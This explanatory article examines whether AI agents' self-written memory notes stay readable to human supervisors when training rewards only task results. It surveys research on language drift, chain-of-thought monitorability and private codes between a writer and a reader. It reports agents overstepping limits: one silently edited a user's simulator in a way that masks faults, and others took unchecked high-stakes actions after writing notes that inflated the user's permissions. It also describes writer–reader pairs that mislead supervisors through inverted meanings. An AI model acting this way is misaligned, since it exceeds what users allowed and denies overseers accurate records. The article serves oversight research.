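# Keeping the Notes AI Agents Write for Themselves Readable to People

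## How agents write notes for themselves, and what makes a note readable

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to work through a task in many steps, such as opening files, running commands and choosing what to do next based on the results. The model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and it keeps nothing from one session to the next unless the surrounding software supplies it again. Agents therefore write *memory notes*, text that an agent stores for itself or another model to use in a later step, session or task. The *writer* is the model that produces the note, and the *reader* is the model that later acts on it; the two may be the same model. People can also look at these notes, but the system runs even if nobody does.

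Cassano and Rush, in *Training Composer for longer horizons*, give an example from Composer, the coding agent of the software company Cursor. A user wanted the video game Doom to run on a simulated processor, and supplied the game's source code and the simulator, a file called vm.js. While working, the agent condensed more than 100,000 tokens (words and pieces of words) into a note of about 1,000. Shortened and put in simpler words, part of that note comes to this:

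> The game builds, but no picture file has appeared in tests. The run ends in the abort routine, so something fails before the drawing loop. I changed vm.js because it ran out of memory. Reads outside valid memory now return 0, which can hide bugs. The 4 MB setting may be too small, so 6 MB is worth trying. The next step is to find what calls abort.

The same content in private shorthand might look like the following line, which is invented:

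> bld+ bmp0 abt<loop vm* oob0 z4?6 >>abt^

A reader who has learned the shorthand can take the same next step from either version. A supervisor who hasn't learned it needs the plain note. From that she learns that the job is unfinished although the build succeeded, that the memory setting is a guess, and that the agent has edited the simulator the user supplied, in a way that may mask faults. The user might object to that edit, or at least want to check it, but hardly anyone would notice it in the shorthand, where it appears as "vm* oob0". Cursor trains Composer's notes on how the task turns out, and the real notes were still readable, so such training might lead to shorthand like this but doesn't always.

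### The loop of writing and reading

Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Player to Master*, give a compact description of the loop for an agent that plays a series of games against one opponent. Write eₜ for the record of game t, mₜ for the note after it, and G for the writer. Then

mₜ = G(eₜ, mₜ₋₁), with m₀ empty.

Step by step:

1. The reader plays game 1 without a note, which produces the record e₁.
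2. The writer takes in e₁ and the empty note m₀, and produces m₁.
3. The reader plays game 2 with m₁ in its input. It has no access to e₁, so everything it can use from game 1 has to be in the note.
4. The writer takes in the new record e₂ and the old note m₁, and produces m₂, which replaces m₁.

Anything the writer fails to carry from the old note into the new one is lost unless the software has kept the original record elsewhere. The reader's choices in game 2 depend on m₁, and the writer produces m₂ from the record of those choices. A mistaken note can therefore lead the reader to play in ways that never test the mistake.

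Many systems keep a whole store of notes. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, a survey by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), divides the work into formation (turning experience into candidate notes), evolution (merging, correcting and deleting notes) and retrieval (picking the notes that suit the current task). The reader still acts on the retrieved notes, not on the original experience.

### Working summaries, lasting files and latent memory

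An agent writes a *working summary* during a single long task. It needs one because a day of coding produces far more text than a context window holds. *Compaction* replaces the working history with a shorter summary so that the agent can continue. In *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026), compaction starts when fewer than 10,240 tokens of room remain. The software adds a fixed request for a summary of the goal, the completed actions, the unresolved errors and the likely next steps. It then clears the history and restarts the agent with its standing instructions, the summary and the two most recent turns. *RECAP* (2026), another study of compaction, calls the result a "handoff summary". At the next compaction, the agent summarises the earlier summary along with everything since, so a fact from the first hour reaches the last only if the agent keeps it in every summary.

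Agents use lasting text files to carry information between sessions and tasks. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), the agent has a folder of markdown files, which are plain text and open in any editor. One file records what happened on particular occasions (episodic memory), and another holds general knowledge drawn from those events (semantic memory). After each reset, the agent receives the full semantic file but only a one-line summary of each episodic entry. The paper's justification for this arrangement is that such a memory stays "inspectable, editable, and a symbolic record" of what the agent has done.

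*Latent memory* consists of vectors, long lists of numbers that the model takes in directly. People can't read it until someone builds a tool to translate it into words. Cassano and Rush report that compaction into vectors is currently much slower than compaction into text. This gives developers a practical reason to keep using text for now, but the reason is unrelated to oversight, and better engineering could remove it.

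Encryption can also make a note unreadable, however clearly it is worded. OpenAI's developer guide describes a compaction service that returns an encrypted item, "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable", for the developer to pass back on the next request. The developer cannot read the item or tell whether it contains text or vectors. OpenAI's own staff may or may not be able to understand it.

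### Three sources of pressure on notes

Developers want notes that help, and they have three main ways of getting them.

The mildest approach is to ask the model for the kind of notes wanted. *Memory as Belief* (2026) prints the prompt its system uses to turn past attempts into notes. The prompt calls for "concise, high-signal reusable reasoning memories" and lists eight rules, including generalising one-off names and numbers, stating a concrete check instead of vague advice, and preferring fewer, stronger notes. Several of these rules would also help a human reader, though none of them mentions one. The starting text of the memory files in *Is this machine playing?* does mention a reader, but that reader is the model itself: "Put yourself in the mind of your future self reading this file". Instructions don't change the model's language habits, so a model that writes ordinary English will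 mostly continue to do so.

Selection chooses among existing notes without changing them. In *MemComposer* (2026), the agent's past attempts yield a fixed bank of notes, and a separate model learns which notes to provide, how many and in what order. It proposes several sequences for each query, another model attempts the task several times with each sequence, and training favours the sequences that led to success. If the bank holds a terse note and a clear one with the same advice, and the terse one happens to help the model doing the task more, the terse one will be provided more often.

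Reinforcement learning also affects how notes are worded. The developer trains the writer with a *downstream reward*, a score based on how well the reader later performs, not on the note itself. According to *RECAP*, recent work on trained compaction typically uses task success as the objective for both actions and summaries. Li and colleagues give every part of a run, including the summaries, the same final reward. They considered a separate reward for summary quality but left it out because a hand-designed measure may not capture which details matter for continuing the work.

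They also have evidence that it is worth training models to write better summaries. They kept the agent's model fixed and changed only the model that wrote its summaries. On SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software bugs, the success rate was 49.0 percent with the weakest summariser and 55.5 percent with the best. This gap gives developers good reason to use rewards to train how models write notes, but the success rate doesn't measure whether people can read those notes.

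### How a later win reinforces a note's words

A common method for this kind of training is group-relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced for mathematical reasoning. "Policy" is the field's word for the model under training. The trainer has the model attempt the same thing several times, scores the attempts, and makes the model more likely to produce those that beat the group's average and less likely to produce those that fell short. The amount by which an attempt i with reward rᵢ beats its group is its *advantage*:

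Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Older methods estimate how good each output is on its own, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, while GRPO scores an output only relative to other outputs from the same prompt.

Take an invented case. A poker agent has finished a game, and the writer produces four different notes from the same record. The reader then plays the next game once with each note and ends with 4, 1, 1 and −2 chips. The mean is 1, so the notes are 3, 0, 0 and −3 away from it. Dividing by the standard deviation, about 2.12, gives advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. (In their system, MemoPilot, Cai and colleagues leave out the division and work with the plain differences.)

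Suppose the winning note is "opponent bluffs late; cd river", where "cd" stands for "call down", a poker term for matching the opponent's bets to the end. Training applies the same positive advantage to every token in the note, so it reinforces "cd" along with "bluffs", even though "bluffs" may be the word that won the game. It also makes every token of the losing note less likely, even if that note was in excellent English and the reader just played badly on that try.

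A single update changes little, because GRPO removes the incentive to change a token's probability beyond a set limit. If the limit is 20 percent and the writer gave "cd" a probability of 0.02 at that point, raising it above 0.024 doesn't improve the training objective any further. Over thousands of groups, chance associations between wording and results partly cancel, and the writer shifts toward wording that tended to go with better results.

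Instead of groups, CompactionRL uses an older method, proximal policy optimization. A second network estimates how well a run is likely to go, and the trainer compares the result with that estimate. In both cases, the reward comes from the finished task.

### Readable, true, complete and in use

In agent memory, *legibility* is how well a person, or a stand-in for one, can tell from a note what the agent reading it will take from it. Legibility is easily confused with accuracy, completeness and faithfulness, but a note can have any one of these four properties without the others.

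The clearest published distinction between readable and complete text concerns reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working out an answer, rather than memory. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) scores legibility from 0, for gibberish or text in a different language from the prompt, to 4, for text that is easy to follow throughout. Muddled or mistaken reasoning can still earn a 4 if a person can follow it. A separate score, coverage, measures whether the trace contains all the steps needed to reach the answer. An encoded trace that nobody can read may get full marks for coverage if an expert who decoded it would find every step there. The invented shorthand about Doom is likewise unreadable but correct.

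The definition of readability has to go a little further for notes than for traces, because it includes the reader. A person may easily follow a sentence and still be wrong about what the trained reader does with it. This is why work on language drift, the movement of a model's wording away from human usage, distinguishes structural drift (lost grammar), semantic drift (fluent wording that no longer fits what it describes) and pragmatic drift (wording that people and the trained reader interpret differently).

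*Accuracy* means that the note agrees with what happened. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily a clear note can be inaccurate. In the study, several Claude models did small coding chores, such as deleting an out-of-date to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me". The agent finished the chore and wrote a note. One note said in part, "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions", which any supervisor can understand but which goes well beyond what the user agreed to. On a five-level scale of how broad a permission is, 93 percent of 599 notes were broader than the user's instruction, by about two levels on average.

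Errors also build up when a model keeps revising its notes. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) picked 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved every time without memory. They gave it the same puzzles one at a time, with correct solutions, and had it update a written set of lessons after each one. When it used those lessons, its accuracy on the puzzles fell to about 54 percent. Accuracy stayed at 100 percent when the model wrote its lessons in one pass over the whole set, so the repeated rewriting caused the drop, not the material. One cause the researchers identify is that a lesson loses the conditions under which it applies. The reader is then left with a confidently worded general rule that is often false where they would use it.

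*Completeness* means that the note contains what the later task needs. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, gives the example of a first-day instruction never to call the production database directly, which survives one round of summarising but is gone by the third. The remaining note may still be readable and true, and reading it will not reveal the loss. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) points out that users who can open an AI companion's memory see its contents at one moment, but nothing shows them what the system discarded.

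*Faithfulness* has two meanings in this literature. Du uses the word for recall that is accurate and current. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, use it for whether the agent's decisions causally depend on the experience it is given, which is the more useful sense here. Performance dropped when they shuffled the steps in raw records of past attempts or substituted records of unrelated tasks. Often little changed when they garbled key parts of condensed notes, swapped in irrelevant advice, or replaced all the text with strings of symbols. In one system whose only memory was condensed notes, removing the notes hurt performance, but filling the same space with symbols hardly did. A supervisor of that system could read every note, find it sensible, and learn almost nothing about why the agent acted as it did.

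This result holds for agents whose underlying models were not trained on their notes. It may not hold for a writer trained for thousands of rounds on downstream reward. Such training rewards only notes that change what the reader does, and it could plausibly make notes both more faithful and less legible.

Recent reports on reasoning traces also treat readability and faithfulness as separate matters. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) list them as separate links in a chain that monitoring depends on. They quote a Google DeepMind report that describes the traces of its Gemini 4 Argon model as "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation" and also calls the model harder to monitor than its predecessors.

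### Ways to measure readability

*Perplexity* measures how surprising a text is to a language model. The judging model goes through the text and assigns a probability to each token given the ones before it; perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of those probabilities:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens) )

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. If the model gave every token a probability of one in four, the perplexity would be 4. Gibberish has a higher perplexity than ordinary prose, so the measure is good at catching broken grammar. It doesn't measure whether a note is true, and it gives worse scores for things a good note needs, such as file paths, error codes and unusual names. A private code made of common words in common orders would score well even though other readers couldn't understand it.

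*KL divergence* compares two probability distributions. Applied to notes, it measures how far the trained writer's choices of words have moved from those of a reference model, usually the same model before training:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × log( P(x) / Q(x) )

where P is the trained writer, Q the reference and x runs over the possible next tokens. Say the reference would write "call" with probability 0.9 and "cd" with probability 0.1, and the trained writer is now split evenly. The divergence is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. Standard versions of GRPO include this quantity as a cost in training. It gives the distance a writer has travelled and no information about the direction. A writer that has learned something true and useful about an opponent moves away from the reference just as one that has invented an abbreviation does, and a few altered words can change the sense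 of a long note while adding very little to the total.

Readability formulas are much older than language models and need none. The Flesch Reading Ease score is

206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

and higher means easier. It suits schoolbooks and insurance policies, where long words and long sentences do cause trouble. For notes it can go badly wrong. The text "Bmp no. Abt yes. Vm cut." has two words per sentence and, if each counts as one syllable, scores about 120, almost the highest value the formula can give.

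A rubric comes closer to measuring whether a person can read the text. Emmons and colleagues had a language model score traces on their 0-to-4 scale. To check the method, they deliberately corrupted some traces by encoding them, rewriting them in a made-up language or swapping words for nonsense, and the legibility scores fell sharply. On uncorrupted traces, five models from 2025 scored between 97 and almost 100 percent. Davies and Bearman's framework, which used to track the share of reasoning tokens that count as human language, has since switched to a rubric score. The weakness of this method is that the judge is a model. It may understand shorthand that a person couldn't, and it can't detect when the trained reader takes a plain sentence in an unusual sense.

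In a *reader test*, someone answers questions using only the note. For the Doom note, the questions might be whether the job is finished, which of the user's files the agent changed, and what it will do next. The coverage score of Emmons and colleagues similarly depends on whether a person with the user's expertise could reach the same answer from the trace without further hard steps.

When people are tested on what a note means, the source of the correct answers affects what the test measures. If the answers come from the original record, a wrong answer may mean that the note is unreadable, false or incomplete, and the test doesn't show which. If they come from what the agent does after reading the note, the test measures legibility itself, and it can reveal a sentence that seems plain to people but that the agent reads differently. Either version is slow, takes people's time, and assesses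 only what the questions cover.

### What people want readable notes for

The most immediate use of readable notes is finding mistakes. A developer who sees an agent repeat a bad move can look in its notes for the rule behind it, provided the rule is in words she knows. But a rule that is easy to read can still be hard to check. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a study of an agent that learns unfamiliar puzzle games, points out that an agent can test a scripted rule by running it on earlier moves and revise the rule if the results differ, which it can't do with a rule in prose. Most people find scripts harder to read, so the best arrangement for catching errors is arguably to write each rule both as a sentence people can follow and in a form a machine can test.

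Correcting a note takes more than reading it, because the person has to predict how the new wording will affect the agent that reads it. She can make a fair guess if the note is in ordinary language, but if it is in shorthand she would have to learn the code first, and a mistake could make the note worse.

Notes are also read by whoever takes over the work. Composer's Doom note has a section on what is still broken, addressed to "the next assistant". That assistant might be the same model an hour later, a newer model from another company, or an engineer. All of them can read plain language. If the notes are in a private code, only the reader that learned it can understand them, and a team that replaces its model could lose whatever the old one had learned.

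Oversight is the most important reason to keep notes readable, because one note can affect many actions. Du warns that a single bad write can spoil a memory for many later steps. Liang and colleagues measured a similar effect by loading the notes from the small coding chores into fresh sessions with simulated high-stakes tasks, such as changes to payments. Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted without the necessary check in under 1 percent of runs. With them, it did so in 66 to 81 percent of runs, depending on the set of tasks.

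A supervisor who had read those notes beforehand could have struck out the offending line, which she could not have done if the notes were in code. But in the same experiments, the judged breadth of a note did not reliably predict how much harm followed, and the researchers conclude that text-only audits are not enough. Giving the agent the raw transcript of the chore, which is exact as well as readable, also led to unsafe actions in 10 to 60 percent of runs across Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A supervisor would have found nothing wrong with the text in those runs, because the fault lay in how the agent applied it.

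## Why rewarding results leaves the wording free to change

Supervisors need notes they can read, but rewarding only the results doesn't keep them readable. If a plain note and a coded one lead to the same actions, they earn the same score, so the reward favors neither. Whether the wording changes depends on what else happens in training.

Most of the evidence on this comes from reasoning traces, which resemble memory notes in that a model writes them and then acts on them. But a model using a trace can still see the question it is answering, while the reader of a note usually can't see the experience the note is based on.

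*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) is the most thorough treatment of this topic. In RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the final answer and gives 1 point if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Users of current models already complain about odd prose. One example from the paper, in the style of Anthropic's Claude models, is "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which in ordinary English is "Only owners can merge". Sullivan and Koller ask whether rewarding right answers is enough by itself to allow such changes in wording, and how far the changes can go.

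### Drift as a distance from human language

Write x for the prompt, z for the trace and y for the answer. A model π assigns a probability to every pair of trace and answer, given the prompt. Let P be the distribution of traces and answers that people would write for the same prompts. Nobody can compute P, but the proofs only need it to exist. Language drift is then

LD(π) = average over prompts x of KL( P(·|x) ‖ π(·|x) )

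This is the KL divergence introduced earlier, with people as the first argument and the model as the second. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats.

Because the divergence is taken in this order, it grows when the model almost never produces something that people do produce, and it is much less sensitive to things that only the model produces. A model that writes and answers just as people do half the time and produces gibberish the other half has a drift of at most log 2, or about 0.69 nats, because it produces every human text at least half as often as people do. A model that wrote flawless English but never used one phrase that people sometimes use would have infinite drift.

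### The three theorems

Sullivan and Koller treat an RLVR run as any sequence of model versions whose expected reward never goes down. The expected reward is

R(π) = average over (x, y) of π(y|x), where π(y|x) = Σ π(z|x) × π(y|x, z), summed over all traces z

The sum runs over every possible trace, so it makes no difference which one the model writes as long as the right answer follows.

**Theorem 1.** Across all RLVR runs from a given starting model, drift has no upper limit:

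sup LD(πₙ) = ∞

The proof builds such a run. It uses a second model that, for each prompt, always writes the trace people would be least likely to write and then gives the best answer. The run blends more and more of this model into the starting model. The reward never falls, because the second model answers at least as well as the starting one. Meanwhile, the probability of every other trace shrinks towards zero, so drift grows without limit.

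**Theorem 2.** Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example traces and answers. For any such run there is a finite number γ with

LD(πₙ) ≤ γ

The examples come from a fixed distribution at a fixed distance from human language, so a model whose fit to them never gets worse can't drift arbitrarily far from human language. The limit may still be large. The theorem would hold even if the examples were in private shorthand and the model learned to write that way.

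**Theorem 3.** Let B(ε) be the set of models with drift of at most ε. For every ε there is a larger δ such that

max R over B(δ) > max R over B(ε)

Any limit on drift also limits the reward. To prove this, Sullivan and Koller mix the best model within the limit with a perfect one. The mixture gets a higher reward than any model within the limit, so it must exceed the limit.

Sullivan and Koller stress that, under Theorem 1, RLVR permits drift but doesn't necessarily cause it. They cite a finding known as RL's Razor, that reinforcement learning tends to settle on solutions close to the model it started from. But they take Theorem 3 to suggest that developers can't make the traces of frontier models easier to monitor without hurting performance. If that were right and also applied to memory, keeping notes readable would always hurt performance.

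### Drifting without changing a word

Drift as defined here covers the answer as well as the trace. For a given prompt, it splits into two parts:

KL( P(z, y) ‖ π(z, y) ) = KL( P(z) ‖ π(z) ) + average over human traces z of KL( P(y|z) ‖ π(y|z) )

The first part is about wording, and the second is about what comes after it.

Suppose people write one of two notes, equally often, and answer correctly half the time after each. A trained model writes the same two notes, also equally often, and answers correctly 99 percent of the time. The wording part is zero. The answer part is

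0.5 × log(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.01) ≈ −0.342 + 1.956 ≈ 1.61 nats

If the model improves to 99.9 percent, drift rises to 2.76 nats, more than twice the drift of the model that produces gibberish half the time. Each further nine, such as going from 99.9 to 99.99 percent, adds about 1.15 nats, without limit, even though no word has changed.

The proof of Theorem 3 depends on this feature. The perfect model has infinite drift because it never gives the wrong answers that people sometimes give. The proof doesn't restrict the model's traces, which could be exactly the ones people write. If only the wording part were capped, even at zero, the reward could still come arbitrarily close to the maximum, provided the model can answer well after any trace. Theorem 3 therefore shows that a model can't outperform people while reproducing their mistakes, but it doesn't show that plain wording reduces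 performance.

Sullivan and Koller anticipate the objection. They consider a task that people mostly get wrong, so that most human traces for it are wrong too. If a model kept writing traces like these and still answered correctly, it would be writing wrong reasoning followed by right answers. The traces would no longer mean to the model what they mean to people, which they also count as language drift.

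This is pragmatic drift, and for some notes the reply is convincing. If a poker note reads "opponent never bluffs" and the trained reader responds by calling every late bet, the sentence has changed its meaning between writer and reader. The reply is weaker when a note is merely incomplete. "Opponent bluffed twice late in game 3" leaves room for both good and bad play, and a stronger player who understands the sentence as everyone else does will still win more often. Both cases raise the answer part of the measure and leave the wording part unchanged, so the measure can't distinguish them, but a reader test could.

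### When the reader can't see the experience

In Sullivan and Koller's setting, the model sees both the input x and the trace z when it answers, so it could in principle ignore the trace. The reader of a memory note sees only the note, so the reward depends on how much information the note contains.

In an invented example, opponents come in two equally common types, and each note is one of two sentences, "bluffs late" or "plays straight". People who write notes from the game records choose the right sentence 80 percent of the time. If a trained writer matched them exactly, a reader could respond to the right type at most 80 percent of the time. A writer that chooses correctly 99 percent of the time raises that limit to 99 percent, but its notes drift 0.43 nats from the human ones. A strict cap on drift in the wording of memory notes can therefore reduce reward. But the drift here comes only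 from correcting human errors, so the notes are as plain as before and more often true.

Another writer might choose the wrong sentence 99 percent of the time, and its reader might learn to take each sentence as its opposite. This pair wins as often as the honest pair, so a downstream reward can't distinguish them, but a supervisor who trusts the notes will almost always be misled. The drift measure detects this case, at 3.19 nats, because it compares each note with what people would write from the same record. Perplexity would not reveal the problem, because neither sentence is unusual.

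Theorem 1 also needs adjusting. Its proof uses a model that writes one fixed, meaningless trace per prompt and gets the answer from the prompt. With memory, the reader would have to guess if the note contained no information. But a private code would work. If each plain note has its own string of symbols, a reader that has learned the code loses nothing, and drift is again unlimited. Such a code requires a reader that learns along with the writer. If the developer keeps the reader fixed, the writer benefits only from changing to wording that the reader already understands. The wording can still change a good deal. In a 2026 study by Zhu and colleagues, cited by Sullivan and Koller, prompting alone turned text into a form that models could use and people couldn't read.

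### Thirty training runs on school arithmetic

To see whether drift happens in practice, Sullivan and Koller trained three small base models, which had so far learned only to continue text. The models were Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, with about 1 billion parameters each, and Qwen2.5, with 1.5 billion. The researchers trained each model on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems with worked solutions, using RLVR and, separately, supervised fine-tuning on the worked solutions. They ran each combination of model and method five times, for a total of 30 runs.

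The researchers couldn't measure the traces' distance from human language directly, so they tested how well other models could follow them. They gave three small instruction-trained models ten opening portions of each trace, from none of it to nine tenths, and had them guess the final answer from each. A guess counted if it matched the trained model's answer, even if that answer was wrong. The guessing models did not see the question, so this is the part of the study most like reading an agent's memory.

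The legibility rows below show the area under the curve of correct guesses for RLVR minus the area for supervised training. Negative numbers mean the RLVR traces were harder to follow.

| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after RLVR | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Accuracy after supervised training | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Legibility to other models, best versions | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.02 |
| Legibility to other models, matched accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | 0.01 |
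| Legibility to sibling runs, best versions | −0.17 | −0.09 | 0.56 |
| Legibility to sibling runs, matched accuracy | −0.15 | −0.14 | 0.39 |

Supervised training made Llama and Gemma more accurate, and more accurate models might simply write clearer traces. Sullivan and Koller therefore repeated the comparison with versions of about equal accuracy (the matched rows), and the gap remained.

In the sibling rows, the guessing models were the other four runs of the same model under the same training method. The RLVR runs of Llama and Gemma followed one another less well than the supervised runs did, which suggests that each run's language had changed in its own way. A developer who wants one copy of a model to monitor another's notes can't assume that similar training taught both the same language.

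The drift in these runs is mild, and most of it is semantic. In one problem, Aaron has 25 jewels and Siobhan has 2 fewer. One RLVR-trained Llama calculated Siobhan's total as "2 - 25 = 23". In a problem about the total number of sheep in three cities, Llama gave 240 as the total for all three, then added Seattle's 20 sheep and answered 260. A person can read every sentence, but anyone who stopped at the false total would expect the answer to be 240.

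Sullivan and Koller attribute the difference between the models to how new the task was to each. Before training, Qwen could already solve about 61 percent of the problems, but in two thirds of those cases it kept writing after its correct answer and made up further questions, so it got no credit. Much of what it had to learn was when to stop. Llama could solve about 8 percent and Gemma about 3 percent, so they had to find new ways of working and, according to this explanation, picked up new language habits as a side effect.

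The explanation fits, but it rests on three models. The task was familiar to only one of them, Qwen, which differs from the other two in more than familiarity. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of tasks and suggests another possibility. The researchers trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only right answers. They then removed the answer from each trace and checked whether GPT-4o-mini reached the same conclusion with and without the question. By this test, traces became less sufficient on 17 of the 40 tasks. Traces reliably became more sufficient only where accuracy had risen by more than 50 points.

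In Sullivan and Koller's study, Qwen gained 59 points, Llama 21 and Gemma 11. Qwen's traces may have stayed readable because the task was familiar, or because the traces contributed a lot to its success. Separating these explanations would require a task that is new to the model and on which training still brings a very large gain, and neither study isolates one.

None of the 30 runs capped drift, and Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that they have not tested Theorem 3 empirically. The closest evidence comes from Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They had two copies of a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters write each solution to a competition problem together, with a coin flip at every new word to decide which copy continued. Only one copy, the senior, learned from the result. To succeed, it had to write text that the other copy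 could continue.

Working alone afterwards, the senior did about as well as a model trained in the ordinary way. When the two copies took turns, step by step, the senior kept 99.8 percent of its solo score, against 94.3 percent for the ordinary model. The untrained twin also predicted the senior's traces slightly better, at 0.118 nats per token against 0.129, although there was no difference on problems from AIME, a demanding school competition. These results don't contradict Theorem 3, which concerns the highest possible reward, because these models were far from reaching it. They suggest that, at the scores training actually reaches, a model can stay close to the original language with almost no loss of performance. The twin is a language model, though, and Jiao and colleagues note that successful handoffs don't prove that it understood the reasoning.

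### The disputed case of DeepSeek-R1

The best-known evidence of illegible text in large models comes from Jose (2025), *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*. Jose gave reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, graduate-level science questions from the GPQA dataset without the usual answer choices, and GPT-4o scored each reasoning trace for illegibility. R1's traces averaged 4.30, and 29.4 percent scored above 7. Jose also cut off QwQ's traces where they became illegible and had the model answer from what was left. Accuracy fell considerably, which Sullivan and Koller cite as a sign that text that looks like nonsense to people can still be useful to a model.

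The R1 figures did not replicate on a different host. Jose had reached the model through an outside hosting company. When the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist ran the same code through another host, in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the average score dropped to about 2.3 and no trace scored above 5. The share of correct answers rose from 36.6 to 40.5 percent. On the questions whose original traces had been the most garbled, the model's error rate fell from 78 to 48 percent. These differences point to a fault in how the first company ran the model, since an effect of training would have appeared on both hosts. Jose replied that he found this "pretty convincing" and that his paper did not support some of its claims.

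A second replication, *What counts as illegible reasoning?* (lbernick, 2026), also found no garbled text from R1. QwQ's traces scored as badly as before, or worse, but scores for the same traces varied widely between grading models. GPT-4o gave worse marks to traces in which QwQ hesitated or backtracked, and to traces with long passages in Chinese, although nearly all of the sampled passages made sense in translation. It is therefore uncertain how much of QwQ's text is really illegible.

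The cutting test is also hard to interpret. Cutting a trace where it becomes hard to read also removes any clear working after that point, and leaves the model to answer from unfinished reasoning. Accuracy might fall for those reasons alone.

### Useful, or merely unpunished

In discussing the replication, Jose and nostalgebraist found that they had meant different things by "help". Odd text may work better than no text, which is what the cutting test measures, or better than plain text that does the same job. Only in the second case would making the text readable hurt performance. Jose had earlier collected 100 answers to each of 100 questions and found very little overall relation between how legible a trace was and whether its answer was right. Clearer traces were right more often on some questions and less often on others.

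The best evidence that unusual wording can be better than plain wording comes from models that mix languages. In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) compared models at successive stages of training. An ordinary instruction-trained Qwen model switched between Chinese and English on 8.8 percent of Chinese maths problems, while QwQ-32B-Preview, a related model with outcome training, did so on 77.4 percent. In saved versions of another model, mixed-language answers tended to beat the others in their group, and GRPO makes answers that do so more likely. Blocking English words lowered QwQ's accuracy on Chinese versions of the problems by 5.6 points.

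Some of the language switches have an obvious use. The English "undefined" is a single token with one meaning in mathematics, while the Chinese equivalents take two tokens and are more ambiguous. Yet blocking English improved results on problems from the Chinese university entrance exam. Training had evidently given the model a general habit of switching that helped on some material and hurt on other material. Blocking words also forces a model to depart from its usual output, which may account for part of the 5.6-point drop. DeepSeek's developers, who rewarded R1 for keeping to one language, also reported a loss in performance.

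Language mixing also appears mainly in text that the reward doesn't score. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found more of it on harder problems, but mostly in the traces. The final answers tended to stay in the language of the question. A bilingual supervisor could read most of this text, and Sullivan and Koller doubt that it counts as drift, since bilingual people mix languages too. Jiao and colleagues give a more troubling example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which solves the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games while planning in an algebraic shorthand it invented.

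The content of a trace affects a model's answers in at least some settings, although some researchers have argued that it hardly matters. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) describes models trained on problems paired with traces from different problems. They did about as well as models trained on correct traces, and sometimes better. If that were generally true, odd wording would be harmless. But *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports that when the same swap was tried on grade-school problems of increasing length, the swapped-trace model's accuracy fell sharply as the number of operations grew. In Sullivan and Koller's models, replacing a trace with one of similar length from another problem cut the probability of the original answer by roughly 0.8 to 0.9 for the RLVR-trained Qwen runs, 0.6 to 0.7 for Llama and 0.3 to 0.5 for Gemma. These models were therefore using their drifted traces,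 although this doesn't show that the drifted wording worked better than plain wording would have.

A useful trace can still contain habits that do nothing. Such a habit can become common by chance, like "cd" in the poker notes, and nothing then removes it because it neither helps nor hurts. *Backtracking is Decorative* gives an example in plain English. Reasoning models often interrupt themselves with "Wait" or "Actually" and try something else. When the researchers suppressed the internal signal behind these interruptions, the interruptions became about half as frequent and the models gave the right answer as often as before, although many people assume that interruptions improve reasoning.

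A whole trace can also stop affecting the answer. Yu and colleagues cut each trace short at successive points and measured how much the model's answer changed. By the end of training, it hardly changed on 18 of their 40 tasks, which suggests that the answer was already determined before the model began to write. Training without traces brought similar gains on tasks of this kind. Memory notes are less likely to become irrelevant in this way, because the reader can't fall back on the original experience. But if the reader needs only one sentence in a note, the words around it can still change freely.

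Models may also pick up odd wording from their training data. In *the unintelligibility is ours*, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn examined traces from DeepSeek V3.2 in which the model shortened the names of animals in logic puzzles. The short names did not save tokens. "Dog" is one token, for example, while "Dg" is two, and one passage took 92 tokens with the short names and 89 with full words. Training for efficiency would be unlikely to produce a code longer than English. The traces also contained Chinese typing errors of the kind people make when they choose the wrong character for a sound. 1a3orn concludes that the model was imitating people's hurried notes in its training data.

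OpenAI's o3 is harder to explain this way, since its traces included strings such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". In the comments on that post, a researcher who had worked on o3's traces wrote that the endless repetitions came mainly from later safety training, but that ordinary training for capability had already given some words new meanings. nostalgebraist objected that many other companies' models, including some more capable than o3, write much more normally. The researcher answered that those companies may have trained their traces to read well, which outsiders can seldom check. They disagreed about what happens when nobody intervenes, and neither could point to a controlled comparison.

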